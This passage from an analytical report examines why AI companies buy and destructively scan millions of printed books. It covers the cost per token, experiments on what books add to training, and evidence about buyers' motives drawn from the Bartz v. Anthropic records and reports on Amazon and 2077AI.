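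Buyers can avoid most duplicates within their own orders. The dealer told SRF that the buyers took exactly one copy of each title. Overlap with text that a lab already holds is harder to avoid. Google has scanned more than 20 million books, according to an Associated Press report in The Christian Science Monitor. That is almost seven times the number supposedly purchased. Many of the scanned books are still under copyright, and Google has not given rival labs their full text.

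Labs can get much of the older material without buying printed copies. Levine and colleagues, who trained talkie on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, think they could collect well over a trillion. Their sources include books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. According to iamwil's summary in *History-LLMs Project*, the team behind Ranke-4B, another model trained on historical text, has a corpus of 600 billion tokens of time-stamped text. These collections probably overlap, but either could hold as much text as the 3 million books.

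Most free collections have far fewer books published after about 1930, because US copyright typically lasts 95 years. From the late 1990s, text became much more likely to appear online. Buyers are least likely to already have books from the period in between, and the orders the dealer described were mostly for books from those years.

### Cost per million tokens

ThriftBooks lists a used paperback of *Red Sparrow*, a popular spy novel, for $4.99. At 100,000 tokens per book, that is about $50 per million tokens before shipping and scanning. An academic book can cost several times as much, while a dealer might sell unwanted stock for less. According to Bilanz's *Alte Bücher werden in kleine Stücke zerlegt und für KI-Training genutzt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, the anonymous buyers didn't haggle, so they may have paid close to retail prices.

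Герцен, in *Кто и зачем скупает тысячи старых книг по всему миру*, writes that Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on its book project. If it spent $30 million on 3 million books, each book cost $10 and a million tokens cost $100. The true figure could be quite different. Spending $20 million on 4 million books would mean $50 per million tokens, and spending $90 million on 2 million would mean $450.

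Even $450 is cheap compared with commissioning new text. In Villalobos and colleagues' example, 10 million people type all day for $300 billion in total wages, or about $3,200 per million tokens.

Text from old books is expensive compared with the computing needed to train on it. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on a million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations. On a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, this would take 25 minutes and cost about 83 cents. For $30 million, a lab could buy 3 million books or train that model more than twice on 15 trillion tokens it already has.

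The comparison makes books look slightly worse than they are, because a lab can buy them once and use them in every later model. Extra computing also improves a model less if good web text is scarce. Still, web pages cost almost nothing to download, so books at $100 per million tokens are worth buying only if they add something the web doesn't have.

### Tests with and without books

Longpre and colleagues measured what books add to a model by removing them from its training data. They divided the Pile, a public corpus with 22 sources, into nine categories and pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models, leaving out a different category each time. They then fine-tuned each model to answer questions and tested it on 27 question sets.

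| Category removed | Share of the Pile | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8 |
| Books | 7% | −2.7 |
| Pages that Reddit users linked to | 7% | −1.4 |
| Medical papers | 15% | −1.2 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3 |
| Other academic text | 13% | +0.2 |

Removing the books lowered scores about twice as much as removing the same amount of web text that Reddit users had selected. Scores fell most on common-sense questions and questions drawn from web text but, oddly, rose by one point on questions about books. Removing Wikipedia raised the score on one group of questions by 7.2 points, so some of these differences are probably noise.

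The books also contained the most profanity and sexual content of any category. Models trained without them produced less toxic text but were slightly worse at recognising it.

This experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Developers filter web pages much better than they did in 2023, which has probably narrowed the gap between web text and books. The result also provides little evidence about books from 1890, because most of the Pile's book text came from Books3, a pirated collection of largely modern books.

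De la Rosa and colleagues tested larger models, with 7 billion parameters. They built a base corpus without copyrighted books or most copyrighted newspapers, and an extended corpus that included both. They trained one model from scratch on each corpus for the same number of steps, and each run covered about 256 billion tokens, counting repeats. On 28 Norwegian tasks, the model trained on the extended corpus scored 6.73% higher on average.

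To separate the effects, they trained the base model for another 10,000 steps on different kinds of copyrighted text. The gains below are also relative to the base model.

| Text in the extra training | Words | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | 20.3 billion | 6.52% |
| Newspapers | 9.0 billion | 6.37% |
| Nonfiction books | 12.4 billion | 3.22% |
| Fiction books | 5.3 billion | −1.40% |

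Newspapers helped about twice as much as nonfiction books, and adding the books to the newspapers made almost no difference. The base model did not get the extra 10,000 training steps, so longer training may explain part of the gains. Fiction lowered the average despite the extra training, but it made the models' writing more varied. De la Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that they need better tests of what fiction contributes, such as creative writing and understanding plots.

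The advantage almost disappeared when they started from Mistral 7B, which had already been trained on a large, mostly English corpus. They suggest that the model had already been trained on enough text that more made less difference, or that its undisclosed corpus already contained similar material. Either explanation suggests that new books would help a large lab less, since its next model will learn from trillions of tokens with or without them. Training the models to follow instructions also narrowed the gap.

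In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and other authors sued Meta for copyright infringement over its use of pirated books. Meta argued that a single book changed its model's benchmark scores by less than 0.06%, which was no more than noise. An effect this small is expected, since a book of 100,000 tokens is about one part in 150 million of a 15-trillion-token training set. It is weak evidence about the effect of a million books, because their small effects could add up.

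If only the amount of text mattered, the effect of adding even 3 million books would be hard to notice. In a fairly typical scaling law, the part of a model's error that comes from limited data is proportional to D^(−0.3), where D is the number of tokens. Under this law, adding 2% more text lowers that part of the error by about 0.6%. Any larger benefit would have to come from what the books contain.

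Average benchmark scores are a poor measure of what old books add to a model. The titles in the report that Bilanz carried include *Marriage Litigation in Medieval England* and *Home Long-Term Oxygen Treatment in Italy*. A model could learn a great deal about medieval marriage courts without scoring higher on benchmarks. A better test would be to train two models, one with the books added and one with the same amount of extra web text, and ask both about facts that appear in the books but not on the web. No lab seems to have published such a test.

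Books may also be useful because they are long. More than 629,000 of Harvard's volumes run to 100,000 tokens, a length few web pages reach. Cargnelutti and colleagues suggest that the volumes would suit training on tasks where a model has to keep track of a very long text, but they did not train a model to test this.

### Outdated facts and missing subjects

Text becomes less useful for answering current questions as it ages. Longpre and colleagues measured this by building four versions of a web corpus, ending in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and pretraining a model on each. They then fine-tuned the models on news, Twitter posts and scientific papers from particular years and tested them on texts from different years.

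The 1.5-billion-parameter models lost an average of 0.41 points for each year between the pretraining text and the test text. Fine-tuning on text from the same period as the test text did not remove the loss. The two news tasks had the largest losses, at 0.59 and 0.73 points a year. Models with 20 million parameters lost an average of 0.08 points a year, perhaps because they were too small to learn much about any particular period.

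Extending the average in a straight line would put a model trained only on text from 1994 about 13 points behind on a test from 2026. This is a very rough guess, because the corpora in the experiment covered only nine years. It also doesn't apply to a lab that adds 2% old books to a recent crawl, because that lab's model still trains on the recent text and can often identify a passage's period from its wording or subject.

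Newer models also do worse on older text, though the penalty is smaller. For example, the 2022 models did worse than earlier ones on texts from Barack Obama's presidency. Old books should therefore help a model answer questions about the period they were written in, especially if the web has little about it.

How quickly a book goes out of date depends on its subject. A 1985 history of a village is probably still mostly right, while a 1985 tax guide is mostly wrong. Harvard's collection is mostly older, with about 60% of its volumes dated between 1820 and 1920. Literature and language make up 24% of the volumes and law 13%, but technology only 1.7%. The Christian Science Monitor reports that the collection includes discredited medical theories and racist and colonial accounts. A developer could reduce the risk of a model repeating outdated claims by labelling each text with its date, so that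 the model learns to connect those claims with their period.

### Models trained only on old text

Several teams have trained models entirely on historical text, which is the closest thing to a test of clean old text alone. This is a harder test than adding modern nonfiction to a web crawl, because the text is much older and there is no recent text to fill the gaps.

Talkie, the largest such model its developers know of, has 13 billion parameters. Luo and colleagues' TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913. Ranke-4B is a family of 4-billion-parameter models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, trained on 80 billion tokens, according to Kocur.

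Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of talkie on FineWeb, using the same design and the same amount of computing. The twin did better on average in standard tests, but the gap on knowledge questions roughly halved when the researchers removed questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930. The two models were about equal in basic language understanding and arithmetic.

This is direct evidence against the idea that text is better for training just because it contains no AI writing. FineWeb includes some crawls from after ChatGPT's release, so the twin was probably trained on a little AI text, and it still outperformed the model trained on almost none. But the AI share was small, so any benefit from avoiding AI text would have been hard to detect. A twin trained on a 2026 crawl would be a better test.

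The researchers suspect that the remaining gap comes from a different mix of subjects and from OCR errors. In separate experiments, they trained models on human transcriptions of old texts and on OCR versions of the same texts. For the same amount of computing, the OCR versions gave only 30% of the learning efficiency of the human transcriptions, averaged over 63 tests. Cleaning up the errors with simple rules raised this to about 70%.

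If the same loss applied to purchased books, 0.3 trillion tokens of raw OCR text would be equivalent to about 0.09 trillion tokens of perfect text, or 0.2 trillion after cleaning. The price of $100 per million tokens would rise to about $330 per million useful tokens for raw text, or $150 for cleaned text. A textbook from 1985 should lose much less, because OCR is more accurate on modern print. Even so, improving OCR could be a cheaper way to get more useful text from old books than buying more of them.

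Luo and colleagues measured how well several models predict text from before and after their cutoffs, using bits per byte (the average −log₂ p per byte, where lower is better). TypewriterLM scored 1.235 on earlier text and 1.604 on later text, an increase of 30%. For talkie, the increase was 41%.

Age probably explains only part of this. Llama 3.1, which has a 2023 cutoff, showed a 42% increase even though its later texts were at most about three years newer. The earlier and later texts probably also differed in kind.

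Levine and colleagues found a clearer effect of time in nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. Events after 1930 were harder for Talkie to predict, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and the difficulty then levelled off.

Some subjects are missing altogether. When the researchers showed talkie-style models a few Python programs and asked them to write new ones, their only correct answers were single lines or small changes to the examples. One model wrote a decoder for a simple cipher by changing a plus sign to a minus. The models improved slowly with scale but remained far behind models trained on the web, which contains a lot of code.

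Some research benefits from a model trained only on text from before a given date. Economists who test forecasts, for example, need a model whose training text doesn't reveal what happened next. Kocur lists series of models made for this purpose, including one series with a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024.

Levine and colleagues estimate that a trillion tokens of historical text would be enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which was released in 2022 and is less capable than current models.

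Talkie also didn't stay free of AI influence. To turn it into a chatbot, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade its answers and then fine-tuned it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this kind of training, an earlier, smaller version answered in lists, a habit of modern chatbots. A lab that pretrains on clean books would face the same problem if it used other models' output in later stages of training.

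## What buyers' records and orders show about their motive

Experiments on models can show whether old books are worth buying, but not why anyone buys them. A company might want text free of AI writing, text it can't find online, better prose, or a safer legal position, and each motive would lead it to make different purchases.

| Motive | What the company would buy |
|---|---|
| Text free of AI writing | Anything printed before about 2022, starting with the cheapest, and only once AI text had begun to spread |
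| Text not available online | Obscure titles, one copy of each, at high prices if necessary |
| Better prose | Well-written, well-edited books of any date, and few manuals or word lists |
| A safer legal position | Paper copies bought outright, even of books it already has as pirated files |

A company can have several motives at once. For example, it might buy paper instead of files for legal safety but choose titles for another reason.

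### Project Panama

Anthropic seems to be the only buyer whose internal documents about printed books have become public. Three authors sued it for copyright infringement in August 2024. The fullest account of its reasons for buying them is in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, an order that Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 23 June 2025.

Anthropic began collecting books when the web still held little chatbot text to avoid. According to Alsup, its co-founder Ben Mann downloaded the pirated collection Books3 in early 2021 and at least five million more copies from the pirate site LibGen that June. In July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out, the company took at least two million copies from another pirate library.

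The Washington Post reported that an Anthropic co-founder theorised in a January 2023 document that books could teach models "how to write well" instead of mimicking "low quality internet speak". ChatGPT was no more than two months old, so "internet speak" almost certainly meant what people write online. In *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on Anthropic’s Plan to Scan Every Book*, Hershberger (2026) presents teaching models to write well as the aim of the company's whole scanning project, which began about a year after that remark.

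Alsup describes the motive similarly. He writes that Anthropic came to value books with accurate facts, well-organised analysis and gripping stories, and above all "good writing" of the kind "an editor would approve of". It also became convinced that books were the most cost-effective way to build a world-class model. Alsup thought it could have done without them by spending more on staff writers, engineers to improve bad examples, and computing.

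Anthropic switched to paper books because it had become "not so gung ho about" training on pirated ones "for legal reasons", according to company files quoted by Alsup. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey asked major publishers about licences that spring but let the talks lapse, and his team approached distributors and retailers about printed copies instead.

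Anthropic called this effort Project Panama. *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions* (Price, 2026) excerpts a Washington Post article that quotes a planning document: the project was an effort "to destructively scan all the books in the world", and "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this." A scanning company that later worked with Anthropic wrote in its proposal that the client wanted to convert between 500,000 and two million books in six months.

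By then Anthropic could have been thinking about AI text, since Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 6% of crawled pages already contained some. But Alsup doesn't mention AI text in his account of why the company wanted books, and the Post doesn't quote any document that does. The court unsealed more than 4,000 pages and journalists have quoted only a few lines, so a remark about AI text could still turn up. The documents can't show what Anthropic wanted in 2026, when there was much more AI text on the web.

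Anthropic's use of the books suggests that it built a large collection before selecting books for training. It often bought tens of thousands of books at a time, mostly from large second-hand dealers, and planned to "store everything forever". Engineers then picked out the books they thought best for training. Anthropic trained two models on different subsets of the scanned books, each a fraction of the total. A preference for better prose may therefore have influenced which books it used for training more than which ones it bought.

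Anthropic already had pirated files of some of the books it bought, so buying them gave it neither new nor cleaner text. The obvious explanation is that it wanted legal safety, although some overlap was probably unavoidable in such large batches.

Meta's records suggest a similar demand for books, but in digital form. The Post reports that a 2024 internal Meta email called access to a digital trove of books "essential" for competing with its AI rivals. Meta had approved using LibGen in December 2023, after what an internal email described as an escalation to "MZ", apparently Mark Zuckerberg.

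### Why the court's ruling favours paper

Fair use in US copyright law allows some copying without the owner's permission. A judge weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it someone copied, and the effect on the work's market. Alsup applied these factors separately to training, scanning and piracy.

He found that training was fair use because it was "exceedingly transformative". The models learned from the books to produce something different, and the authors did not allege that Claude had given users infringing copies of their work.

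Alsup ruled on narrower grounds that scanning the purchased books was fair use. Anthropic had paid for each copy and was free to keep or discard it. Scanning saved space and made the text searchable, and there was no evidence that the company had shared the files with outsiders. Because Anthropic destroyed the paper copies, Alsup wrote that "one replaced the other." He did not excuse the pirated copies, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims about them.

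Paper therefore has a legal advantage unrelated to its age or contents. An e-book usually comes with a licence that restricts copying, and a training licence has to be negotiated with the publisher, but a lab that buys a second-hand paperback needs neither. Alsup accepted that authors might have been able to charge more for digital copies if he had ruled the other way, but held that copyright did not entitle them to that extra income.

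The ruling also gives labs a reason to destroy the books. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2025) says a key consideration in the court's conclusion was that the digital copy replaced the print original. Alsup found Anthropic's use "even more clearly transformative" than the uses in earlier cases where the number of copies had gone up by at least one. A lab that kept the print books might still win, but its position would be less certain. Kenneth Heafield, whose startup Last Token acquires books, has written that it destroys them "to keep things legal per Bartz v Anthropic".

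This protection could be temporary. Alsup is a trial judge, and other judges don't have to follow his ruling. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, argues that earlier decisions, including *Hachette v. Internet Archive*, established that changing a work's format is not transformative.

Project Panama began more than a year before the ruling, so the ruling can't have prompted it, but it may have encouraged other buyers. In *Thoughts on Bookselling in the Age of AI*, the Oregon bookseller Scott Brown writes that from the second half of 2025 AI companies wanted more books than the largest second-hand dealers could supply. Small shops began to notice the demand in the spring of 2026. The timing fits a response to the ruling, but it would also fit growing concern about AI text.

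### What the orders have in common

Rare Book Monthly observed that the bulk orders cover subjects too scattered for any collector or researcher to want them all. One Texas dealer's orders included a textbook on Russia's post-Soviet economy, a Victorian novel, a 2012 guide to Texas civil procedure and a book about a Swedish comedy team, according to Dow Jones' *AI's Need for Content Has Put Rare-Book Dealers in a Bind*, the English version of the Wall Street Journal report that Bilanz carried. The Law Society of Ireland's *Destructive scanning and the ‘fair use’ doctrine* gives the further example of a guide to the SSIA, an Irish savings scheme that ended in 2007.

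A buyer looking for good prose is unlikely to start with a savings guide or a procedure manual. Brown sold a 1975 checklist of the languages of Irian Jaya, in western New Guinea, which consists largely of classifications, maps and a word list. But such books contain facts that might not appear in a model's other training data.

The prices are hard to explain if the buyers only wanted clean text. Brown sold four books for $439, or about $110 each, to buyers he believes were AI companies. At 100,000 tokens per book, that is about $1,100 per million tokens. For the price of one of those books, a company could buy 22 paperbacks at $4.99 each, ThriftBooks' price for *Red Sparrow*, all just as free of AI text.

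Another seller tested how much price mattered. Jessica DuPont of Half Moon Books, in New York State, had been getting one or two orders a month through the marketplace Alibris. In March 2026 orders rose to as many as 60 a day, according to Hell Gate's *The AI Book Devourer Is Feasting on New York's Bookstores*. Most were for obscure academic works, such as commentaries on the Greek philosopher Theophrastus. She raised her prices by 10% and the orders kept coming. They stopped after two months and brought in about $38,000 in total.

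The buyers paid high prices for obscure books, as one would expect if they wanted text that isn't online, but they also bought books that are easy to find. In a reply to readers on his Substack newsletter, downtownbrown, Brown said that one of his four titles was still in print and that the buyer had simply bought a used copy at half price. For two of the others, he had the only copies on the market.

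The buyers' preference for books with an ISBN suggests that they choose books more mechanically, by working through a list of ISBNs. Publishers began using ISBNs around 1970, so a buyer using such a list would order almost nothing older. That would explain why the German dealer SRF interviewed saw orders mainly for nonfiction published since 1970, with one copy of each title. In the passage FlowingData quotes, Maiberg reports that a bookseller suspects AI companies are working through the whole list, because the very large orders never included rare books without ISBNs.

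The same limit appears in Anthropic's court papers. Brown reports that its lawyers repeatedly defined a book as a written work with a 10- or 13-digit ISBN, so "all the books in the world" meant most books from about 1970 onwards. He adds that the company chose used copies because they were cheaper.

A buyer who wanted only text missing from the web would have good reason to include books published before ISBNs. Many books from the 1930s to the 1960s are still under copyright, and many have no digital edition on sale. Leaving them out makes sense mainly because software can use ISBNs to place orders and avoid duplicates. A company trying to cover a catalogue would buy one copy of each title, across unrelated subjects and with little concern about price, whatever it hoped to gain from the text.

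Covering a catalogue could also involve far more books than the 3 million in the July reports. Nobody has published a count of the books scanned destructively for AI, but one estimate from the book trade puts the total at more than 50 million. At 100,000 tokens each, 50 million books would hold 5 trillion tokens, though much of that text would be duplicated because different companies bought the same titles.

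The best sign in the orders that buyers are concerned about AI text would be a sharp cutoff in publication dates at the end of 2022. People online claim that the orders have this cutoff, but nobody appears to have published the lists that would confirm it. A shortage of newer books would not be enough evidence, since second-hand shops stock fewer of them.

### The 2077AI request

The only detailed order list to become public is the one emailed to the Haarlem bookseller Pieter de Vries. Sataua reports that the sender gave her name as Natalia and her company as 2077AI, and asked for prices and shipping costs to China. SmarterArticles adds that 2077AI presents itself as a non-profit foundation in Singapore that builds open datasets. The sender did not mention AI in the email or say what the books were for.

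De Vries took the request for spam and didn't reply. He told Sataua that several other Dutch antiquarian dealers had received it and also dismissed it as a scam. The list is therefore evidence of a request but not of a purchase. Its 3,001 titles were mostly from 2020 and 2021 and covered business, education, engineering, public policy and medicine.

These are among the newest books that almost certainly contain no chatbot text, so a company worried about both AI writing and outdated facts might well choose them over books from 1994. But it would presumably also want books from 2022, because ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year and most books take months to produce.

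The list could equally be one part of a larger catalogue, divided by year and publisher. The sender asked a specialist in old and rare books for recent academic titles, which suggests she wrote to many dealers without looking closely at what they sold. More lists from 2077AI could settle the question. Titles from 2024 would suggest a larger catalogue, while lists that all ended in 2022 would suggest a concern about AI text.

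2077AI probably wanted these books because it lacked cheap or lawful access to digital copies. It is unlikely that the books had never been digitised, since publishers such as Wiley and Oxford University Press sell most of their recent academic books in digital form. Alsup's ruling would be of limited use if the scanning took place in China, because it applies only US law.

### Identified and suspected buyers

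Dealers had connected the orders with AI companies before the July coverage. NL Times' *Rare book dealers fear tech firms are destroying obscure editions* (2026) reported their concerns on 25 June. In August, The Irish Times' *A ‘bananas’ order for 5,000 obscure titles from a bookshop in Galway* (2026) described similar suspicions in Galway and Berlin, where orders ran from €10,000 to €50,000. For most of these orders, the link to AI is still inferred from what the buyers chose and how they behaved.

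Amazon is the clearest exception. 404 Media's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* describes an order of about 1,000 books that came through the marketplace Biblio. According to Tech Brew, the tracker travelled from California through Milwaukee and Colorado to VGT3, the Amazon site in Las Vegas. Workers there scan books destructively.

In 404 Media's *Inside the Warehouse Where Amazon Scans and Destroys Books for AI Training*, an anonymous worker said that many of the first books were brand new and some were still sealed. Others seemed to have come from libraries. The worker also described German and Russian books and whole pallets of Japanese ones. The worker had heard that staff in the next area scanned the barcodes to weed out duplicates and books Amazon didn't need.

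The purchases look more like an attempt to fill gaps in a catalogue than a search for old text. Buying books published after 2022 would be strong evidence that the buyer wasn't worried about AI contamination, but the worker gave no publication dates, and a sealed book can be decades old.

Amazon told 404 Media that it buys books "to help develop and improve the products and services our customers use". It did not say which AI products it meant, according to eWeek's *Amazon Is Reportedly Buying and Destroying Books to Feed Its AI*. The worker said staff had at first heard the scans were for Kindles, Amazon's e-readers. VGT3 was already running in about August 2025, when someone described the work there on Reddit. Amazon had probably planned the site before Alsup's ruling, which came only two months earlier.

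Other tracked books show how contractors can hide a buyer's identity. Dow Jones reports that a seller in the Pacific Northwest put trackers in two shipments. One book reached an Illinois address that matched a scanning company's, but this doesn't identify the client. The other stopped near at least two Amazon facilities in Las Vegas before moving on to Mexicali, Mexico, where the map shows a recycled-paper plant. The marketplace Alibris told DuPont that her orders came from a new client but that it didn't know where the books ended up.

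| Buyer or suspected buyer | Evidence | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Court records of millions of purchases | Good writing, cost and legal caution, in its own files |
| Amazon | A tracked order, workers' accounts and its own confirmation that it buys books | Better products and services |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk's post asking its AI team not to cut up rare books | None |
| 2077AI | A request for 3,001 titles, with no confirmed purchase | None; it did not answer Fortune |
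| Zoom Books, a Canadian company | Press reports of bulk orders in Germany and Switzerland | Ordinary recycling and trading; it denies the allegations |
| "Green Parrot Project", "Blue Finch Project" and similar names | Marketplace orders from unidentified companies | None |

No AI developer appears to have named AI-text contamination as its reason for buying books. ISBNdb, a would-be supplier that has withdrawn its offer, made the explicit claim. Anthropic told Sataua that it buys books through regular commercial markets and that none of its programmes acquire or destroy rare or antiquarian ones. It also said it trains Claude on public web data, commercially acquired datasets and data it generates itself, so it evidently doesn't object to all machine-made text.

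The companies' silence is weak evidence of their motive, because many of them are trying to avoid notice. Rare Book Monthly reports that non-disclosure agreements have kept most of the bookshops that sold to them quiet, and an AI company might not want to announce that products like its own are contaminating its training data. Anthropic's internal files are better evidence, because they were written for colleagues and were expected to stay secret. The reasons for buying print books that have emerged from them are writing quality, cost and the law.
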